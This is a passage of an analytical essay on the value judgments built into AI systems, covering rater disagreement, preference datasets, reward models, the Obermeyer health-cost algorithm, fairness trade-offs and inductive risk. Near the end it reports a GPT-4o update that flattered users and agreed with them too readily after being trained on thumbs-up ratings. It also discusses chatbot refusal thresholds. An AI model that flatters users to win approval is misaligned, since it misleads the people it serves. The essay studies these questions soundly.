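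Each rule has merits. Counting everyone equally treats raters as equals and may match the make-up of the website's users. But even a unanimous smaller group would lose unless at least 31 of the other 80 raters agreed with it. Giving the groups equal weight gives each member of the smaller group four times as much influence as each member of the larger one. It also makes the result fragile, because the figure would fall to exactly 50% if one of the 16 changed their mind. Deferring to the smaller group makes sense if its members bear the harm, but they might then decide what everyone else may say.

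The company may have made this choice earlier without noticing. If it had recruited equal numbers from both groups and they had answered at the same rates, a simple majority would have produced 52.5%. Whoever sets recruitment quotas is therefore already deciding how much each group counts.

Part of the disagreement could still be about facts. Perhaps the comment contains a phrase that the twenty recognise as an insult and most of the eighty have never heard. The company could explain the phrase to the eighty and ask them again. If most of them changed their answer, the twenty had known more, and deferring to them would be like deferring to a doctor who can read an X-ray. Any disagreement that remained would be about how hurtful a comment must be before it counts as abuse.

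Real labels show the same kind of difference. According to Gururangan and colleagues, earlier research found that Perspective, a popular tool for detecting toxic comments, gave ratings in line with the attitudes of conservative, white, female raters, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic. Developers could keep every rater's answer and train the software to predict each group's reaction, which preserves information that a single label loses. But the software still has to leave the comment up or take it down, so this method only delays the choice between the groups.

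### Whose preferences train a chatbot

Developers also have to decide whose comparisons go into a chatbot's preference data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a large public dataset of such comparisons that Meta collected. The paper compares it with HH, a 2022 dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and PRISM, a 2024 dataset focused on conversations about values. For PRISM, 1,500 people compared answers from 21 language models.

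| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People who made them | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with a demographically balanced group | None | US, UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The 115 people behind HH made an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons each, so each person could noticeably affect a model. Community Alignment spreads the work across more people and records how different people judged the same prompt, so developers can see where they disagreed. But its sample still consists of people who took paid work through a data-labelling platform. Where Meta balanced the sample, it did so by age, gender and ethnicity, not by religion or politics.

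Someone must choose not only the people who compare answers but also the answers they compare. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the dataset will never record that anybody wanted a religious one.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants saw everyday requests and picked the best of several answers, which the researchers had written or selected to express different values. The answers ranged from traditional to secular, and from stressing economic and physical security to stressing self-expression. Participants' choices differed a great deal within each country. The researchers put the same requests to 21 leading language models,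 whose English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. The models' range covered only 41% of the participants' scores. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

The survey probably makes people look more divided than they are in ordinary use, because its answers were designed to differ and its main analysis excludes cases where people picked a standard answer from Meta's own model, Llama. The finding about the models doesn't depend on these choices. Developers usually produce candidate answers by giving a model the same prompt several times with some randomness. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four such answers included none on the traditional side, or none that stressed security.

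When the researchers asked a single model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then tried to train models to favour particular values, using a separate AI system both to choose the preferred answers and to grade the results. Models retrained on ordinary candidate answers did little better than chance against the originals, while those retrained on the more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. This shows what a model can learn from each set of answers, though human raters would be less consistent than an AI system applying one value to every comparison.

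The new method is a technical improvement that someone without training probably wouldn't have found. But it also makes a value question more visible, because developers who can put almost any view among the options have to decide which views belong there. The survey contrasted, for example, progressive and traditional gender roles. A developer might offer both, or might refuse to train a model on answers that tell a woman to obey her husband, however many people prefer them. And if a survey finds that 60% of people in a country want religious comfort after a loss, developers still have to decide whether a chatbot should offer it to everyone, ask first or adapt to each user.

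### From preferences to behaviour

Developers often use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score. A standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, says that if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a religious answer and 40% a secular one. The reward model fits these preferences best by scoring the religious answer about 0.41 higher. The formula ignores who the raters were and weights every comparison equally, so people who supply more comparisons have more influence. The standard method merges disagreements this way by default, so nobody has to argue for it.

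The developers then train the chatbot towards answers with high scores while keeping it fairly close to the model they started with. According to Christian and colleagues, this procedure aims to make an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly scores count. Suppose the original model gave the religious answer 10% of the time and the secular one 90%. With β at 1, the finished model gives the religious answer only about 14% of the time, even though most raters preferred it. With β at 10, the figure is about 87%. Engineers have a good technical reason to limit β, since a model trained too strongly towards high scores can exploit mistakes in the reward model. But β also affects how far the raters' preferences can overcome the habits the model picked up from its earlier data.

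The reward model has such habits too, because developers build it from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at the score of every possible one-word answer. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and a Llama-based one to forms of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Similarly, in the larger study, the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, and the Llama-based models to words about individual achievement and ability. The difference was medium-sized and already present in the language models before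 preference training.

To see whether more human preferences would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In separate runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially, almost four times as many as PRISM contains. When the researchers added models built on Qwen, another family of language models, 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between Qwen and the other two.

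These experiments used fairly small models, and preferring one word over another is very different from giving bad advice. They also don't show which documents led to "Love" or "Freedom", since Gemma and Llama differ in more than their data. Still, they are good evidence that human values enter a model through more than its preference data. A company could recruit a perfectly representative group of raters and still get different results depending on which language model it started with.

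### Where the choice is purely technical

A defender of the technocratic objection can fairly point out that plenty of data work has nothing to do with anyone's values. Engineers repair corrupted files and delete exact copies of pages that a crawler saved twice. Dodge and colleagues call it relatively straightforward to remove "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless filler text that designers use. They also found that C4 contained between 2% and 25% of the correct answers to several standard tests of text generation. A model trained on the answers can copy them, so anyone who wants the tests to measure ability has a reason to remove them from the data.

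People who disagree about religion, politics or fairness would all make these choices the same way once they understood the facts, which is a good reason to call the choices purely technical and to leave them to experts. Elish and Boyd go too far in saying that AI technologies are "never neutral" if they mean that every such step involves a contested value. If they mean only that every step serves some purpose, a technocrat can agree without weakening the case for leaving these choices to experts.

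Small changes in a task can move it out of this class. Deleting exact copies is simple, but engineers who delete near-copies must decide how alike two texts have to be. Whether a copy is redundant also depends on what the system is for. If 10,000 people send a government the same letter about a new road, a developer training a general language model has good reason to keep only one copy, because the rest add nothing new about language. A developer building a tool to summarise public opinion would first have to decide whether 10,000 people who signed a campaign's letter should count as much as 10,000 who wrote their own.

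Repairing data can raise a similar question. Suppose most of the hospital's corrupted records come from one clinic with an old computer system. Restoring them from a backup is a technical job that doesn't require consulting patients. If there is no backup, the team could delete the damaged records or pay staff to re-enter them from paper files. Deleting them is cheaper, but the software would have less data on that clinic's patients and might rank them less accurately. An engineer can estimate the loss of accuracy, and the hospital must then decide whether preventing it is worth the money.

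## What value judgments go into an AI system's goal?

To set the goal of the hospital's software, people must choose the data, and they must also decide what to use as a measure of need, how bad each kind of error is, what counts as fair treatment of different groups, and how much of one aim to give up for another.

### From a purpose to a quantity

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example from hiring. A company wants software that picks out applicants who will be good employees. It has records of lateness but no direct measure of how good an employee is, so it might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage, even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. The company could use sales or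 length of service instead, and each would favour somewhat different applicants.

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they make such choices. They mostly made do with the data they had, rather than defining a concept and then collecting data to fit it. They tried one quantity, swapped it for another if a model couldn't predict it well, or combined several outcomes into one. They wanted the quantity to capture what they cared about, but also to be simple, predictable, affordable and easy to use in other settings. None of these criteria directly concerns who will gain or lose. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this way of working is, but they suggest how a team can end up with a goal that nobody would have chosen for its own sake.

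Sometimes a team has to use a proxy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts true criminal behaviour, which nobody can fully observe, with health needs, which a hospital could measure through detailed assessments if these were practical. A hospital that uses cost as a proxy for need because assessments are too expensive has decided, perhaps sensibly, how much a better measure is worth.

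### Health-care cost as a stand-in for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial product that predicts patients' medical costs. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk were automatically considered for a programme of extra care, and doctors received a prompt to consider those above the 55th.

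If the score measured need, patients with the same score would be about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The software nevertheless predicted cost accurately for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. The software didn't use race as an input, but a model that predicts cost accurately will tend to rank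 a Black patient below an equally ill white one.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows who and what fell into the top 3% of scores under each label.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
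|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed only moderately in how much cost and illness they captured, but the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first label to the last. A team that compared only the models' accuracy could have missed this.

Obermeyer and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% of those above the threshold. This increase measures the size of the gap, and a hospital shouldn't expect the same rise from a new label.

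Doctors' discretion did little to close this gap. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

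### Was it a technical mistake?

A defender of the technocratic objection can claim this case as a success for experts. Specialists found a fault that patients could hardly have noticed, traced it to the label and removed most of it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* similarly describes the episode as a set of gaps in knowledge. Data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access to care would affect a measure based on cost, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect too little past treatment.

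UnitedHealth Group, which sold the software, defended it by saying that the cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do" (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). New York's regulators were not satisfied, and told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. The regulators and the company disagreed about what the software was for, even if they agreed on every number in the study.

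Whether predicting total cost was a mistake depends on what the hospital set out to do. For a hospital that wanted to find its sickest patients, it was a mistake, and data could reveal it. Some hospitals had also signed contracts that made them bear part of the financial risk of their patients' care, so they had a reason to care about cost itself. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost "reasonable" because reducing costs was one of the programme's goals. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further, arguing that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity as a reliable measure of how much care people use. On that account, the fault was ethical, because cost is not an adequate stand-in for need when people have unequal access to care.

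The technocrat can still fairly argue that even a manager who cared only about money would have done better to consider avoidable cost than total cost. Evidence on these programmes shows that they do not reduce spending overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises. But after experts have ruled out total cost for both purposes, the hospital must still choose between a label under which Black patients make up 21.0% of the top group and one under which they make up 26.7%. Either choice can be a mistake only if the hospital has already decided how to weigh savings against illness. Someone also had to decide how much health and cost would each count in the label that combined them.

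Some errors in choosing a target are much more clearly technical. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction software for child welfare, health care and employment. Past decisions distort the records in all three settings. A child may have been safe because social workers investigated the case and helped the family, but a model trained on such outcomes will rate similar children as low-risk. A social worker deciding whether to close a new case needs to know how children with similar records would fare on average without help, while an ordinary model predicts how they fared on average, whether or not they were helped.

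One repair is to train the model only on cases that past workers closed. This works if the records include whatever affected both the workers' decisions and the outcomes, and if workers closed some cases of every relevant kind. Without a hint in the instructions, none of the six older models made such a repair for child welfare or health care. The five newer ones did so in 23% of answers on child welfare and 2% on health care. With full instructions, nearly every answer was correct. Anyone who wants to know the risk if no help is given has the same reason to make this repair, whatever their politics, so it is a job for experts.

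Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly assigned AI assistants an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of expert analysts chose their assistant's measure. If that result holds more widely, an assistant's default could determine what a system predicts before anyone compares the alternatives.

### The cost of each kind of error

A model might give a patient a 30% chance of needing emergency care next year. The hospital has to decide how high this probability, q, must be before it offers the patient a place in a preventive programme. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (a place given to someone who would have been fine) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (an emergency that the programme could have prevented). "Cost" covers any kind of harm, including pain and fear as well as money.

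If the hospital offers a place, its expected cost from error is (1 − q) × C_FP. If it offers nothing, the expected cost is q × C_FN. Offering a place is better when

q × C_FN > (1 − q) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the hospital should act when the probability exceeds 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. With the same model, the patient with a 30% chance gets a place under the second judgment but not the first.

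Engineers play an important part by making the software's estimates accurate. If it gives a 10% chance of an emergency to patients whose real chance is 30%, the rule will lead to bad decisions however bad each kind of error is. Economists can estimate the price of a hospital stay. But neither group can discover from the data how many wasted places are as bad as one stroke. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" when they study how decisions throughout science depend on how bad the possible errors would be.

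The rule also assumes that the hospital has room for everyone above the threshold. If the number of places is fixed, managers might work down the list until the programme is full. But if the last place goes to someone with a 30% chance, the hospital is still acting as if a miss were about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Managers who think misses are nine times as bad have a reason to pay for more places.

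Opinions can differ widely on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) mentions estimates for criminal justice in which a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad. By the rule above, a ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of about 28%, and a ratio of 15 gives about 6%. A defendant with a 20% chance of reoffending would therefore count as high-risk under one estimate and low-risk under the other. The two errors also harm different people, since a false alarm can bring a harsher penalty for a defendant who would not have reoffended, while a miss can leave a stranger the victim of a crime.

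### Measures of fairness that conflict

Even a threshold that everyone accepts can affect groups differently. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, which was also true.

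To explain how this can happen, Chouldechova uses four quantities:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who have the outcome, such as reoffending.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags.

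The four are tied together by arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here is the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%. The tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, people the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, people the tool flags | 100 | 40 |
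| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the tool misses a fifth of the people with the outcome. But a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, no choice of threshold can make the positive predictive value, false-negative rate and false-positive rate all equal across the groups. In the COMPAS data Chouldechova analysed on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the formula, if the positive predictive value and false-negative rate were equal for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

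Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for scores. A given score should correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. People who have the outcome should get the same average score in every group, and so should people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly, and they can nearly hold only if one of these is nearly true. The theorem applies to human judges as well as to software, so replacing the tool with a person would not remove the conflict.

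Each measure has a serious argument behind it. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for another, officials would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. But a defendant who would never have reoffended can reasonably complain that his group's base rate makes him more likely to receive a harsher penalty. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to settle such conflicts, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The proof shows that better engineering cannot satisfy everybody, but it doesn't settle which measure to choose.

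How a score is used affects which measures are most relevant. In court, a high score can bring a penalty, so false alarms are especially worrying. In the hospital, a high score brings extra care, so patients have more reason to compare how often the software misses people in each group who need help. The label matters too. The cost-predicting software treated Black and white patients alike when its scores were compared with later spending, but not when they were compared with illness. With COMPAS, the recorded base rates leave out undetected crimes, so some of the difference between the groups might come from policing rather than the defendants' behaviour.

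Technical work can reduce the conflict. If the tool in the table improved until 95% of its flags were right in both groups, and still missed a fifth of the people with the outcome, the false-positive rates would fall to about 4% and 1%. The ratio between them would be the same, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged, and many of them would probably care more about that than about the ratio.

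### Weighing one aim against another

The hospital may want to help the sickest patients and to save money. A simple way to combine the two is to give each patient a score from 0 to 10 on each aim and calculate

total = w × need + (1 − w) × savings,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose one patient scores 8 for need and 2 for savings, and another scores 4 and 7. With w at 0.5, the totals are 5.0 and 5.5, so the second patient gets the place. With w at 0.6, they are 5.6 and 5.2, and the first patient gets it. Somebody has to pick w, and past records can only show what w would have matched earlier decisions.

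In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone cannot remove the vagueness from goals such as safety. They distinguish uncertainty about norms, where a standard exists that a system could learn, from indeterminacy, where people have no earlier standard or consensus. They criticise much work on AI alignment for assuming that human preferences have a precise structure that a machine can discover.

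The idea of a hard choice comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when they are very different in kind and neither is better, though it may still matter a great deal which one a person picks. Parity differs from equality, because a slight improvement to one of two equal options would make it the better one. A person torn between becoming a lawyer and a musician doesn't usually settle the matter on learning that the law pays ten dollars more. A weighted formula cannot represent parity, because when two totals are equal, ten dollars of extra savings decides who gets the place. Since the formula always produces an answer, it can make a hard choice look like a calculation.

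Chang was describing a single person's choice. Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which in their view makes the weighing political. They want developers to set up channels through which the people affected can help shape a system's criteria. This seems right for cases of real indeterminacy, but a hospital shouldn't assume that its case is one of them. Patients and staff might agree that need should count for much more than savings, and then a survey would settle most of the matter. If they remained divided, the hospital would learn more about the disagreement through better channels, but someone would still have to set w.

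When nobody raises such questions, engineers are likely to fall back on what their field rewards. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. In more than 3,500 sentences, they found 59 qualities that the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Most (68%) mentioned no need in society, and only two referred to possible harms.

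Leaving justice out of a paper is weak evidence of indifference to it, since the subject may have little bearing on a faster training method, for example. Identifying the values in each paper also took judgment, and pairs of readers agreed only moderately about them, though they agreed well about which values were most common overall. Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines its leading values in ways that concentrate power, an interpretation that is more contestable than the counts.

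A larger, more recent count shows broadly similar priorities. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used software to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Fields close to AI, such as computer vision, stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Mentions of seven of the ten values rose over the decade in AI-related fields, so researchers may have become more explicit about their reasons. But the software relied on lists of words, and Birhane and colleagues had found that such methods miss values expressed indirectly. Both counts also end before the recent growth of chatbots.

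### Goals for language models

A company that trains a chatbot usually wants it to be helpful, cautious and neutral on disputed questions. Each of these goals raises problems like the hospital's.

Developers need a proxy for helpfulness, and users' ratings are an obvious one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. People often like answers that agree with them, so ratings differ from helpfulness in a predictable way, much as spending differs from illness. Hardly anyone defended the flattery, so this was closer to a plain mistake than the hospital's use of cost was. But even with the flattery removed, reasonable users differ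 on how bluntly a chatbot should contradict someone who is upset.

A chatbot's caution involves the same trade-off as the hospital's threshold. Most people who ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix want to avoid an accident, but a few might want to hurt somebody. Refusing an honest user is a false alarm, and helping a dangerous one is a miss. If a company considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, its chatbot should refuse when the chance of bad intent is above 1%. The threshold drops to 0.1% for a second company that considers a miss 999 times as bad. When one request in 200 has bad intent, the first company's chatbot would answer and the second's would refuse. A better-designed answer could ease the conflict, for example by naming the products to keep apart without explaining how to produce more gas.

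Neutrality can mean several things that cannot all hold at once. Suppose supporters of two political parties ask a chatbot to confirm claims they have heard, and 10% of one side's claims are false and 20% of the other's. A chatbot that corrects every false claim will correct one side twice as often. If the company wants it to correct both sides equally often, it must leave some false claims uncorrected or dispute some true ones. Most people would probably prefer accuracy. On questions such as abortion, where the disagreement is largely moral, accuracy is less of a guide, and whoever writes the behaviour document has to decide which views deserve equal treatment.

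These aims also compete with one another, as they do in medical advice. A patient may ask whether to have an operation that could lengthen her life but leave her in pain, and a chatbot that makes a recommendation has to weigh one against the other. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a set of invented clinical cases for measuring which values take priority when medical AI systems make recommendations to patients. The study, which also surveyed physicians, discusses the risk that a single, highly consistent model could become the default source of advice. Doctors differ in how they weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, so a patient who asks for a second opinion may hear a different view, but she may get the same weighting again if both doctors consult the same model.

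## Can experts handle the technical part and leave the values to others?

People on both sides of the dispute often propose the same compromise, in which the public chooses the ends and experts choose the means. Sætra, who defended technocracy, wanted a democratic process to set society's fundamental goals. Ovadya and colleagues, who want the public to have more power over AI, leave technical decisions to experts. The compromise works only if someone can tell which decisions are about ends and which are about means.

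### Versions of the compromise

The philosopher Thomas Christiano set out one of the best-known versions of this idea in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). In his version, citizens choose the basic aims of society, including how much of one aim to give up for another, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. A voter would need a view on how much unemployment is worth accepting to keep prices stable, but not on how interest rates affect either. Experts might quietly pursue their own aims, so someone has to check on them. In later work, Christiano relies for this partly on non-experts who understand some of the experts' subject, such as political staff and interest groups.

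Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, apply a similar division to automated decision systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They respond to what they call the objection from expertise, which they adapt from a debate about whether workers could govern companies competently. They first answer that being good at making a decision doesn't entitle anyone to make it, so legitimate power requires accepting some inefficiency. They think this is sound in theory but doubt that companies will act on it, since companies often ignore moral demands that cost too much.

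They therefore add a practical answer modeled on insurance. Legislators and regulators license insurers, tell them how much capital to hold and forbid discrimination, but they don't set each customer's premium. Public institutions could likewise write general guidelines for automated systems and leave experts to decide how best to comply.

Insurance also shows how much a guideline can leave open. EU law used to let insurers charge men and women different premiums if statistics showed that their risks differed. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this conflicted with equal treatment, and the practice had to end by December 2012. Even if the insurers' statistics were accurate, the public could have a good reason to stop their use. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves say that reasonable people disagree about acceptable levels of bias and risk. If a guideline only requires experts to "keep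 bias low", they will choose the acceptable level.

*The urban right to AI* avoids some of this problem by giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks. It also keeps residents involved from the framing of a system to its maintenance, and has the city periodically decide whether to commission the system again. But residents can't decide which risks are acceptable without experts' estimates of those risks.

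### Do experts need values to establish the facts?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim, forces scientists to make value judgments. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it does:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
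2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. So scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgments.

A scientist should, for example, demand much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also asked how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He thought his argument was stronger than the familiar point that scientists use values to choose research topics. Opponents could reply that choosing a topic happens before the science starts, but they could hardly say the same about accepting a result.

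In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report how probable the evidence makes each hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. A toxicologist would report a 2% chance that the drug is dangerous, and a health minister would decide whether pharmacies may sell it. If Jeffrey is right, the compromise has a clear boundary, because experts can estimate the probabilities and leave the decisions to the public.

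Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must already have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Johnson explains in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence differs from accepting a claim about it. Someone who is 70% sure that it will rain needn't also decide to accept that they are 70% sure. This seems right for an ideal reasoner, but a published probability usually comes after many decisions about what to measure, which cases to exclude and which statistical model to use.

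Heather Douglas concentrates on these earlier decisions. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she argues that values cannot be completely excluded even from how scientists justify a theory. Philosophers had tried to protect science from values by separating justification from how scientists think of a theory. In an earlier paper (2000), Douglas discussed slides of liver tissue from rats given dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting a doubtful patch as a tumour may lead regulators to restrict a chemical too tightly, while ignoring it may leave people exposed to something that causes cancer. Anyone who later calculates a probability from the counts relies on these judgments, perhaps without knowing it.

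The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the ideal of value-free science by asking scientists to hedge. When pathologists disagree about doubtful patches, they can report both counts and what follows from each. A scientist can also replace "the risk is 2%" with "the risk is between 1% and 5%", widening the range until the claim is beyond reasonable doubt. The claim is then so unlikely to be wrong that the consequences of an error hardly affect whether to make it.

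Betz's advice is good, but nobody can follow it completely. A study with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible versions, and few readers could use a report on all of them. Scientists also make some judgments by trained habit and can't fully put them into words. If the honest range is from 1% to 60%, a minister may reasonably ask for something more useful.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but concludes that, for practical reasons, science advisers still have to make value judgments. Part of her case is about how they must report their results. For example, if a ministry wants every risk marked green, amber or red, an adviser whose estimate runs from 9% to 22% has to pick a colour, and understating the risk could be worse than overstating it, or the reverse. The ministry could reduce the problem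 by asking for the range instead.

### What a risk score leaves undecided

Machine learning seems well suited to Jeffrey's division, because a model can produce a score and leave the threshold to someone else. Johnson examines this defence for COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Tools like COMPAS belong to the first of five steps in the company's guide for practitioners: assessing a person, interpreting the results, making a plan, carrying it out and evaluating what happened. A judge might use the same score to decide who gets bail or who gets help to stay out of trouble, and a wrongly high score is much worse for the defendant in a bail hearing. The company cannot weigh the errors properly without knowing how the judge will use the score, so it has good reason to leave the weighing to the court.

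But someone has already decided what the score measures. Suppose two of the hospital's patients each have a 30% chance of an emergency next year. The first would certainly come to this hospital. The second lives far away and would go elsewhere one time in three, and the hospital would never record those visits. A model that accurately predicts recorded emergencies will score the first patient at 30% and the second at 20%. If a panel of patients then sets the threshold at 25%, only the first gets a place, although both are equally at risk. The panel fully controls the threshold but can't discover the problem from the scores.

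An engineer could correct this with records from other hospitals, and everyone on the panel would probably want the correction. But more records would not settle whether to predict emergencies or chronic illness. If the engineer makes that choice alone, the panel will set the threshold too late to affect it.

Some systems must act before anyone can consider a probability. Johnson compares software that recognises human shapes to switch on office lights with software that recognises them to stop a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. If the software were 70% accurate, its errors would be a nuisance in the office but intolerable on the road. The car has to brake immediately or not at all, so someone must choose how probable a pedestrian has to be to trigger braking before the car leaves the factory. People who use a score can also give it more weight than its makers intended. Johnson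 cites research in which risk scores influenced judges' rulings, often increasing the differences in sentences between groups.

### Means that matter in themselves

People also care about how experts achieve a goal. Suppose the panel asks the hospital to prevent as many emergencies as it can within a fixed budget. The hospital could send nurses to visit patients at home, or give patients a device that tracks their heartbeat and location all day. If the device would prevent slightly more emergencies, experts who follow the instruction exactly will choose it, no matter how much patients dislike being tracked. The panel could add a rule about privacy, but it is unlikely to think of every such rule before seeing the options.

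Architecture, the arrangement of a model's internal parts, seems more clearly a choice for experts. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want collective input throughout the development of AI, but they concede that the details of architecture are usually too specialised for the public to decide directly. They add that architecture affects how much energy a system uses and how well people can explain what it does, and the public may have views on both. They also warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to ignore public opinion altogether.

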